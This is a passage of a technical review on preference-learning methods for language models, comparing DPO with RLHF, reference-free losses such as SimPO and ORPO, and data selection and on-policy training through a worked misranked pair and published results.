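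With ε = 1, the step moves the worked pair's margin from −9 to −7 and lowers the hard-label loss from 0.288 to 0.241. But this reduction does not depend on the pair breaking the condition. Suppose a second pair has the same raters and a reference margin of +20. Its RLHF optimum is +31, which ranks the pair correctly, so the condition holds. Moving the margin to +33 also lowers the hard-label loss from 0.288 to 0.241, because the loss depends only on the change from the reference margin. By this argument, DPO and RLHF diverge on every pair, including those for which they are equivalent under the theorem.

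With soft labels the argument fails on both pairs, because the same step raises the loss from 0.562 to 0.566. The proof of the other direction, that the methods agree when the condition holds, relies on votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model. That half of the proof therefore uses soft labels, while the other half uses hard ones. DPO and RLHF differ here because of the labeling, not the sign of the optimal margin.

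In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that DPO's derivation works whatever the sign of the margin. They argue instead that the two methods have different optima, because RLHF's margin can be negative whereas DPO's goes to infinity. That is true with hard labels, but an infinite margin ranks the pair correctly, so if the methods differ on the worked pair, DPO moves toward the raters' choice.

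DPO and RLHF are fully equivalent only under a condition on which answers the data compare. DPO's loss fixes the margins between answers that appear together in the data. If raters compared only A and B, the loss does not depend on the probability of a third answer, C, while RLHF's optimum assigns C a definite probability based on its reward. Yang and colleagues state this condition as a requirement that the comparisons for each prompt link all the answers in a connected chain. Preference datasets compare only a handful of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt.

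The theorem still shows that a low DPO loss does not guarantee a correct ranking, but Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 already implied this narrower claim. The worked pair at −9 and the second pair at +31 have exactly the same loss. Yang and colleagues also observed the effect in training. Using their worsened references, they tracked the share of training pairs whose margin had risen above the reference's but was still below zero. This share starts at zero, grows as training raises the margins of misranked pairs, and shrinks as some of those margins rise above zero. Under DPO, many margins stayed just below zero.

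They overdraw the contrast between this failure, which they call invisible to standard monitoring, and RLHF, where a developer can diagnose a violated preference and lower β. DPO computes the policy's margin on every pair to evaluate its loss, so recording how many margins are positive takes almost no extra computation. A developer can also lower β in DPO.

### When the model cannot express the reward

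So far we have assumed that the model can set the probability of each answer independently. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, and changing one changes the probabilities of many answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does under that restriction.

Each setting of the model's parameters implies a reward for every answer, β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If some setting implies the true rewards, DPO finds them. Otherwise the problem is misspecified, and DPO returns the rewards that best match the raters' choices among those the model can imply. DPO weights each pair of answers by how often the dataset compares it, so the result then depends on which comparisons happened to be common.

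Their example has one prompt and three answers. The best answer has reward 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives these answers probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, in that order. The reference has θ = 0, which gives each answer a probability of one third. Raising θ favors the middle answer, and lowering it favors the best one. The true rewards rank both of these answers above the worst one, but no value of θ does.

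The dataset has 5 comparisons of the middle answer with the best, 5 of the best with the worst, and 50 of the worst with the middle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the middle answer in 73% of those 50 comparisons. The policy can match this rate only by raising θ, which pushes the best answer down. The ten comparisons that include the best answer favor a lower θ, but they are too few to outweigh the other 50. With β = 1, the two effects balance at θ = 0.40.

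| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, counts of 10, 10 and 10 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |

With the lopsided counts, DPO makes the best answer the least likely and lowers the average reward below the reference model's. IPO has the same problem, but less severely. Balancing the counts fixes most of this, although the worst answer still ends up more likely than the middle one.

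Neither of the earlier explanations can account for this. The example uses the true vote shares and assumes perfect optimization, so training doesn't stop early. The reference makes no ranking error either, because it gives all three answers the same probability and the definition of ranking accuracy counts a zero margin as correct. So DPO introduces the misranking. The example also poses a second problem for the conditional-equivalence theorem, because DPO and RLHF move θ in opposite directions even though every pair satisfies δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β.

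RLHF avoids the loss of reward because its objective is average reward minus a penalty that is never negative and is zero for the reference model. An optimum must score at least as high as the reference on this objective, so its average reward must be at least as high too. This holds for any model, however inflexible, provided that the reward model is accurate. In the example, a direct calculation with β = 1 puts the RLHF optimum near θ = −1, with an average reward of about 1.42.

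### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives every answer in the training data an adjustable number, or offset, and adds the difference between the two answers' offsets to the reward gap in DPO's loss. Without a constraint, the offsets could fit all the verdicts and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO limits them to the part of the reward that the model cannot act on. Formally, the product of each answer's offset and the gradient of its log-probability under the reference must average to zero over the reference's answers.

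In the example, a small change in θ moves the log-probabilities of the middle and best answers by equal and opposite amounts, so the constraint forces these two answers to share one offset. Subtracting an offset of 1.5 from their true rewards of 1 and 2 leaves −0.5 and +0.5, which the policy can represent with θ = −0.5. The 50 comparisons with the worst answer no longer distort θ, because the shared offset accounts for them. The resulting policy ranks the best answer first, although θ moves only about half as far as it does in the exact RLHF optimum at β = 1. AuxDPO's theory approximates RLHF near the reference and is accurate only when β is large.

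AuxDPO outperformed DPO in tests on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often it gave the chosen answer the higher probability on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs. DPO improved this accuracy by 14% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO improved it by 32%. For the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, Llama answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

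They also varied how many of the model's parameters could change during training. If inflexibility is the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are free. It did have a marked advantage when training adjusted only the last layer or a small add-on to it, but it also often beat DPO when every parameter was free.

It is less clear whether these gains come from the mechanism in the theory. The constraint gives one equation per trainable parameter, with two unknown offsets per training pair. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback therefore gives billions of equations in fewer than a million unknowns. Unless the answers' gradients are linearly dependent, the only exact solution is to set every offset to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and add a term that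 keeps the offsets away from zero. The improvement may come as much from this looser version as from the geometry in the theory.

The reversal experiment also provides direct evidence that inflexibility was not the main cause of the misrankings, since the models reversed many more of them once training ran well past overfitting. The models may still be unable to represent the true rewards across all prompts and answers, and shared parameters could plausibly explain why some pairs move the wrong way while the average loss falls. But Gopalan and colleagues report overall accuracies, which do not separate the pairs that the reference misranked.

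### What changes with a reward model and sampling

If inflexibility matters, it need not always favor RLHF, since a reward model can also be too simple or wrong. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on what is misspecified, and that differences in how efficiently the two methods learn from limited data create a further gap. Its experiments used only small models.

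RLHF also handles a misranked pair differently from DPO during training. Its reward model learns from the same hard labels, so it can become overconfident too, but developers can bound its scores. A bound also limits how large an error RLHF can correct. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2, so the largest correction is 2/β. At β = 0.1 that is 20 nats, just enough to bring the worked pair to a tie.

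The larger difference is that RLHF updates the policy on answers the policy generates. Suppose the worked pair's two answers were the only possible ones. At the reference, the preferred answer would have a probability p of about 2 in a billion, so the policy would need to generate about 485 million answers, on average, to produce it once. Even with exact gradients, the initial update to the margin is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the answers tie and about 0.000000002 here. DPO gives the pair a weight of 1/2 in both cases because it takes the preferred answer from the dataset.

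Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this point. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the answers a policy generates to a prompt, so it is low when the policy's likely answers all score about the same. Their first theorem states that the time RLHF needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the starting model's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

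In the two-answer case, the reward variance is p(1 − p)(Δr)². Moving from a tie to the worked pair's margin of −20 divides this variance by about 120 million, which multiplies the V^(−1/3) term by about 500. If every training prompt were like this, RLHF would barely change the model. In practice, a prompt has many possible answers, and we can infer little from one misranked pair about the reward variance among the likely ones. RLHF can raise the reward by shifting probability between answers that no rater compared, while leaving the recorded pair misranked.

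The theory also shows why an accurate reward model may not be enough. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders answers, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost wholly inaccurate one raises it faster. That proof assumes a policy with a separate parameter for each answer, and the whole analysis assumes exact gradients. But in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, when the imperfect one produced more variance. Accuracy still matters, because a policy can exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes.

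Reward variance depends on the starting model as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's. RLHF usually starts from the reference model, so a poor reference can hinder it in two ways. It shifts the optimum toward the wrong ranking, and it may rarely generate the answers that could teach the policy a better ranking. The experiments tracked reward, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning reverses more of the recorded misrankings than DPO does.

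## The case for dropping the reference model

After training, a language model generates answers from its own probabilities, without the reference model. Advocates of reference-free training conclude that the loss should act on the policy's own margin, δ(π_θ), and not on its improvement over the reference's margin. Dropping the reference also saves time and memory, since DPO has to run two models. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, SimPO took about 20% less time than an ordinary DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference separately from training.

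If the reference gave every answer the same probability, its margin would be zero on every pair, and the identity for the ideal policy would reduce to δ(π*) = Δr/β. The ideal policy would then rank a pair correctly whenever most raters chose the preferred answer. On the worked pair, with β = 0.1 and 75% agreement, the ideal policy's margin would rise from −9 to +11.

### Four losses without a reference

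The oldest of the four methods is SLiC-HF, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tested on summarization. It clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning and was competitive with RLHF. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, its loss on a pair is

max(0, m − δ(π_θ)) − λ·log π_θ(y_w|x).

The first term pushes the margin up until it reaches a fixed lead m. The second is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, with weight λ. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this supervised term keeps the policy from straying from the fine-tuned model. It constrains the policy less than the KL anchor does, because it helps keep the probability of known good answers high but does not directly penalize other changes.

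Contrastive Preference Optimization combines a supervised term with DPO's logistic loss:

−log σ(β·δ(π_θ)) − log π_θ(y_w|x).

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) derive the first term by replacing DPO's reference with a uniform distribution, so that the reference probabilities cancel. They also prove that this term is an upper bound on DPO's loss, up to a constant, if DPO's reference is an ideal policy that matches the distribution of preferred answers. Ordinary DPO doesn't use such a reference, so the theorem does not show that the two losses agree in practice.

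Xu et al. (2024) developed contrastive preference optimization for machine translation. For each source sentence, they collected a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by their own 13-billion-parameter model. Two evaluation models scored all three, and the researchers trained their model to prefer the best to the worst. The resulting model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of the WMT translation competition. However, the two evaluation models that chose the training pairs also contributed to the main results, which may favor the new model.

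ORPO merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, were responding to a side effect of supervised fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, the probabilities of the rejected answers rose as well. Their loss adds a penalty for this. Let P(y) be an answer's average probability per token (the geometric mean), and let its odds be P(y)/(1 − P(y)). The loss is

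−log P(y_w) − λ·log σ(log[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)]).

In ORPO, too, the supervised term replaces the reference model as the anchor. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.3%, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained in separate fine-tuning and DPO stages. The standard errors are about one point, so the two models performed about equally, but ORPO needed one fewer training stage.

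SimPO has neither a reference nor a supervised term:

−log σ((β/|y_w|)·log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and γ is a target margin. SimPO's β only sets the scale of the reward, since there is no anchor for it to strengthen. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, which amounts to asking for a lead of roughly 0.2 to 0.75 nats per token.

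SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting model. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to learn without forgetting. They measured the policy's KL divergence from its starting model on held-out preferred answers and found it reasonably small. They concede that, in principle, a model trained without a reference model could reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

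### The gradient on the worked pair

Without a reference model, the weight on a pair's gradient depends only on the policy's own margin. For the plain logistic loss, which is the first term of Contrastive Preference Optimization, Yuan and colleagues give this weight as σ(−β·δ(π_θ)). The table shows the worked pair at increasing margins. The SimPO values assume that both answers have 100 tokens, with β = 2 and γ = 1.

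| Policy's margin (nats) | DPO, β = 0.1 | Logistic loss without reference, β = 0.1 | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| −9 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| +11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| +20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Without the reference, the plain logistic loss keeps the weight above one half until the ranking is right. It also gives a pair that starts at +20 a lower initial weight than this pair, 0.12, whereas DPO starts both at 0.50.

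SimPO pushes on nearly all pairs without concentrating much on the misranked ones, contrary to what the argument about misranked pairs would suggest. Its target margin requires a lead of 50 nats on answers of this length, so a pair's weight barely changes when its ranking flips. This is how SimPO avoids easing off a pair too early.

The advantage over DPO also depends on β. At β = 0.01, the value in Yuan and colleagues' Llama 3 run, the plain logistic loss would give this pair a gradient weight of 0.55 at the start and 0.50 at the tie, while DPO's weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. Dropping the reference would therefore make little difference to the size of the updates at this β.

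### Whether the missing reference explains SimPO's results

Meng and colleagues trained all four methods and DPO from the same starting models and tuned each one. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
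| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO beats DPO in every column, but the other three reference-free methods all lose to DPO in every column, so dropping the reference model is not enough to produce a better model.

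SimPO's other two components, length normalization and a target margin, seem to matter more. Removing length normalization lowered its win rate on Mistral Instruct from 32.1% to 19.1%, well below DPO's. Removing the target margin lowered it only to 30.9%, but lowered the fine-tuned Mistral base model's from 21.5% to 16.8%. Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most practitioners, partly because it avoids a miscalibrated reference. The results support the recommendation better than they support that reason. A cleaner test would vary only the reference and keep the other two components.

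There is some evidence that keeping a policy close to its reference model does more harm when the reference is weak. On the fine-tuned Mistral base model, lowering β improved win rates even though the policy moved further from its starting point. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak model may have little benefit. In some other settings, including Llama 3 Instruct, a β as large as 10 worked better.

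### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference on different grounds. They want a policy's answers to match the proportions in which raters prefer them. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the policy should produce A three times as often as B. RLHF's KL anchor prevents this even when the reward model is perfect, because the optimal policy multiplies the reward's effect by the reference's probabilities. With β = 1, that policy would choose the worked pair's preferred answer over the other about six times in a billion.

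Removing the penalty altogether does not help, because the policy that maximizes reward alone always gives the highest-scoring answer. With a 51 to 49 split among raters, it would never give the minority's choice. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a regularizer R whose optimum is exactly

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers.

The derivation is short. Suppose a prompt has k possible answers with rewards r_i, to which the policy gives probabilities π_i. Training maximizes the sum of π_i·(r_i + R(π_i)), subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the derivative is the same for every answer:

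r_i + R(π_i) + π_i·R′(π_i) = constant.

The desired solution has π_i proportional to exp(r_i), which means that r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants do not affect the optimum, because C₁ adds the same amount for every policy and C₂/π averages to k·C₂ whatever the probabilities are. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Preference matching RLHF therefore maximizes the average of r(x, y) − log π_θ(y|x). Xiao and colleagues prove that, assuming a fully flexible model and perfect optimization, −log π is the only regularizer of this kind that works, up to these constants.

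This objective is equivalent to ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and a uniform reference, so, like Contrastive Preference Optimization, it replaces the reference model with a uniform one. The worked pair's optimal margin becomes 1.10, which makes the preferred answer three times as likely as the other. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the margin would be +11, which also ranks the pair correctly but makes the preferred answer about 59,000 times as likely.

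### Why the reference came back

The plain version of preference matching failed in practice. On the OPT-1.3B model, Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,344 for preference matching and about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability that a model gives each token it generates, so fluent text usually scores low. The gap was much smaller on Llama 2 7B, where preference matching scored 7.15 and standard RLHF scored 5.48.

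The likely cause is the number of possible answers. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are 50,272^100 sequences of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Under the new objective, each sequence's probability depends only on its reward. The reward model has had little training in scoring gibberish, and even if it gives gibberish low rewards, there is so much of it that its total probability can exceed that of all sensible answers. In standard RLHF, the reference model prevents this by making gibberish extremely improbable.

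Xiao and colleagues solved the problem by bringing the reference model back as a filter. Their conditional version applies the entropy term to responses that the reference model gives a probability of at least α, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. Whole responses almost never have probabilities that high, so the filter presumably acts on single tokens, although their theorem about it concerns whole responses.

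The filter can also make misranked pairs harder to correct than they would be under standard RLHF with β = 1. If the reference model puts the preferred answer below the threshold and the rejected one above it, the objective still discounts the preferred answer for being improbable but no longer discounts the rejected one.

To test the conditional version, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities with the reward model's preferences. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On Llama 2 7B with β = 1, standard RLHF scored 2.23 and the conditional version scored 1.57, a 29% improvement. But standard RLHF did better at β = 0.1, scoring 1.53. The best conditional run scored 1.33, so the improvement is 13% when each method uses its best setting. The gap between the best runs is larger on OPT-1.3B,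 where standard RLHF scored 1.16 and the conditional version scored 0.68.

The conditional version had side effects. At β = 1, the Llama model's average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. The model's entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the new regularizer is supposed to encourage variety. The experiments show a closer match to the reward model, but people would not necessarily prefer the answers.

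### Reinforcement learning without a KL term

Reinforcement learning without a KL anchor is safer when a program can check the answers, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running tests on code. The reward stays accurate however far the policy moves, unless the policy starts producing wrong answers that the checker accepts. It also does less harm for the policy to concentrate its probability on one correct answer. Xiao and colleagues ask for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

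Two 2025 recipes for training reasoning models, ByteDance's DAPO and Mistral's Magistral, drop the KL term. Both developers argue that the policy moves far from its starting model anyway. Mistral adds that keeping a copy of the reference model takes more computing power than the benefit justifies.

Success on checkable problems is weak evidence about training on human preferences, where a policy that moves far from its starting point can exploit the reward model's errors. Xiao and colleagues' failed runs are closer to that case because they used a reward model trained on human comparisons. But their objective rewarded variety, so one that only omitted the KL term might fail differently, with the policy settling on a few high-scoring answers.

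### Sensitivity to settings

SimPO replaces the reference model with a target margin, γ, that developers have to choose. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on pairs whose two answers differed little in reward. With β = 2, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1 and 46.9% at γ = 3, but only 3.2% at γ = 6. On pairs with large reward differences, with β = 10, the win rate stayed between 30% and 32% for the same three values of γ.

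Fan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data, but SimPO's target lead per token, γ/β, also differed greatly between the two sets of runs. It ranged from 0.5 to 3 nats in the first set and only from 0.1 to 0.6 in the second. The collapse occurred at 3 nats, at least four times any value in the range Meng and colleagues recommend. SimPO can clearly fail with a bad setting, but these results do not show that it is fragile near the usual ones.

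Training with a reference model is also sensitive to β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β multiplies the gradient in both DPO and SimPO, so changing it also changes the size of each update. In DPO runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the policy's divergence from the reference rose from 0.54 to 0.83 nats per token when β was lowered from 0.01 to 0.002, as expected, since a lower β constrains the policy less. Lowering β below 0.002 reduced the divergence because the updates had become too small.

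### Drift and calibration

SimPO's KL divergence is small on preferred answers, but the model may still drift elsewhere. *ECHO* (2026) studies vocabulary collapse, in which training pushes a model toward producing the same token regardless of context. It traces the collapse to an offset, a shift that builds up across the model's internal representations. When SimPO started from a fine-tuned model, it did not collapse within the standard training budget, but its final offset was about as long as those in runs that did collapse, while DPO's was at most a sixth as long.

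The most direct evidence of harm comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs for one epoch, once with DPO and once with SimPO, and tested both models on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured calibration using expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

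| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8% | 0.357 | 1,615 |
| After DPO | 47.1% | 0.378 | 1,641 |
| After SimPO | 45.4% | 0.390 | 1,687 |

SimPO did more damage than DPO on all three measures, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the reference model has a stabilizing role. But the comparison covers only one model and one SimPO setting (γ = 1). The two methods also differ in length normalization and the target margin, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the extra damage.

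The figures also suggest that SimPO lowered the model's accuracy more than it raised its confidence. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every band, the calibration error is average confidence minus average accuracy. SimPO's error rose by 0.033. Lost accuracy accounts for 0.024 of that, which leaves a rise in confidence of about 0.009, compared with about 0.014 for DPO by the same calculation. Huang and colleagues attribute overconfidence to a growing gap between the scores of the model's two leading candidates for the next token, but this gap grew more under DPO than under SimPO.

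A reference model does not prevent this kind of damage if training goes on long enough. In a separate run, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO for ten epochs, keeping the same frozen reference throughout. Accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first epoch to 42.9% after the tenth, and the calibration error rose from 0.282 to 0.410.

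## The case for changing the training pairs

A developer can keep DPO's loss, the frozen reference and the KL anchor, and change only the comparisons the policy learns from. The argument for this is that many misranked pairs are poor training data, because the model is too weak to learn from them or would almost never write the preferred answer. Developers can drop such pairs, relabel them or rewrite their answers. They can also switch to on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers sampled from the current policy.

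### Finding the hard pairs

A filter could use the reference model's margins to find hard pairs before training starts. If 75% of raters agree and β is 0.1, the ideal policy corrects errors of up to 11 nats, so the filter could drop every pair on which the reference is wrong by more than that. It would drop the pair in the worked example, which has an error of 20 nats. At β = 0.01, the limit would be 110 nats and the filter would keep that pair.

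This filter needs only one pass over the data, but it partly selects for length. For example, it would remove the HH-RLHF pair about VPN providers mainly because the two replies differ so much in length. The remaining pairs would tend to have short preferred answers.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how hard each pair is by training models. They split the dataset into random halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute its DPO loss on the other half. They repeat this for three splits, which gives every pair three losses, and classify pairs with a high average loss as hard. The six training runs take about as much compute as three passes over the full dataset.

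The measure seems to capture something stable. Across 40 runs with four models, 300 test pairs were learned in much the same order, whatever the training sample or random seed. Gao and colleagues counted a pair as learned once β times the rise in its margin stayed above 0.4, which is a rise of 40 nats at the β of 0.01 they trained with. The average loss predicted the order well, with rank correlations of about 0.93.

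However, this kind of difficulty depends on how much the policy improves on the reference, not on whether it ranks the pair correctly. A pair whose margin rises from −50 to −5 counts as easy, although the policy still misranks it. A correctly ranked pair counts as hard if training on other pairs lowers its margin.

### Dropping and relabelling

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it from easy to hard. They compared it with two ways of treating suspect labels. Label flipping swaps the two answers where a separate reward model disagrees with the dataset, and label smoothing treats every label as correct with probability 0.6. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

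| Treatment | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned base | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Label flipping | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Label smoothing | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Dropping pairs helped far more than relabelling them. Training order mattered little, since shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. The result also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO improves when it puts slightly less weight on pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

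The size of the gain is less certain. The plain DPO figures come from Meng and colleagues' earlier experiments. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off after seeing win rates on the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts, though a different judge scored the answers. They also acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which length control may not fully offset.

Relabelling has a further problem on misranked pairs. If a developer flips the worked pair's label, the reference's margin changes from −20 to +20 and the pair counts as correctly ranked before any training, even though 75% of raters chose the answer now labelled rejected. Smoothing is milder but also works against a correction. With a label that is right 60% of the time, the best margin is log(0.6/0.4)/β above the reference's, or about 4 nats at β = 0.1, so the worked pair would end near −16, still misranked.

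Wrong labels do not seem to explain why the hard pairs hurt performance. When Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, performance still dropped once training reached them. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into each batch helped.

### What selection gives up

The reference model misranks a pair when its ranking differs from the raters'. Filtering out all such pairs would leave mostly pairs that the model already ranks as the raters do. By Yuan and colleagues' count, the filter would also discard nearly half of UltraFeedback.

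Gao and colleagues' own results suggest that models can learn something useful from hard pairs. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of a dataset, adding pairs from easy to hard. Keeping too few pairs hurt performance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did best with 64% of the pairs and the 14-billion-parameter model with 81%. A pair that is useless to a small model may therefore be useful to a larger one, and a developer who filters once with a small model and reuses the result loses some of that benefit. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on data ordered by a 3-billion-parameter model than on data it had ordered itself.

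Dropping the worked pair from training does not correct its ranking, because its margin then changes only as a side effect of training on other pairs. Selective DPO's higher win rates come from training on the easier half of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues do not report how the trained models rank the excluded pairs.

### Writing better answers

A developer can keep a prompt and replace one of its two answers. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferred or the rejected answer matters more. They collected five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different combinations of these answers.

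Training with the best answer as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 36.5%. Replacing the rejected answer with the second-best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%, while replacing the preferred answer with the second-worst lowered it to 25.8%. Both changes narrow the quality gap between the two answers, so the gap alone can't explain why the second change lowered the win rate more. In a separate test with identical preferred answers, widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

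Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO learns from a given dataset. Let π_w be the distribution of preferred answers and π_l that of rejected ones. If the two are independent, the policy that minimizes the loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·(π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

The reference model's probabilities remain a factor, but the dataset's design now determines the size of the correction. If a strong model writes the preferred answers and a weak model writes the rejected ones, the correction depends on how clearly the two models' answers differ, and it can be larger than a 75% vote would support.

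However, the formula does not fit ordinary comparisons, because one vote decides both which answer is preferred and which is rejected. When applied to the worked pair's votes, the formula counts the raters' preference twice and gives a correction of 22 nats, which would put the margin at +2. The correct value is still 11 nats, which leaves the margin at −9.

Better preferred answers can also raise win rates without correcting any rankings. Suppose the preferred answers are fixed and the policy generates the rejected ones during training. When β is small, every pair has a gradient weight of about 1/2, so the update is roughly

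(β/2)·(∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)).

The second gradient averages to zero over answers that the policy generates, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, plus a weak pull towards the reference. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, this form of DPO had a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same answers. Chen and colleagues found that such fine-tuning barely improves ranking accuracy.

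### Comparing the policy's own answers

In each round of on-policy training, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, a human or a reward model picks the better one, and a DPO update on the new pairs produces the policy for the next round. The training pairs therefore consist of answers the model is likely to give. The pair in the worked example would hardly ever arise, because the reference model almost never generates the preferred answer in that pair.

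On-policy pairs can still include misrankings. If one model generates both answers independently, each is equally likely to have the higher probability before a rater chooses between them. If the raters' choice is unrelated to probability, the model will misrank half of the pairs. If raters favor longer answers, which usually have lower probabilities, it will misrank more than half. Before the rater chooses, the reference is also equally likely to favor either answer, even in later rounds when a different policy generates both.

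No one appears to have published a count that would test this. Yuan and colleagues' figure of 45% describes UltraFeedback's fixed pairs, and studies of on-policy training usually report win rates. On-policy sampling may still make the errors smaller, because it rarely selects answers to which the model assigns extremely low probability, but this has not been measured either.

### Coverage

The theoretical case for on-policy data depends on coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), assuming the reference model generated the answers in the dataset. Global coverage means this ratio never exceeds some constant C for any policy or answer. Since a policy may put all its probability on one answer, C must be at least one divided by the reference's lowest probability for any answer. An answer with a log-probability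 of −247, as in the GPT-2 Medium example, requires C to be at least about 10^107.

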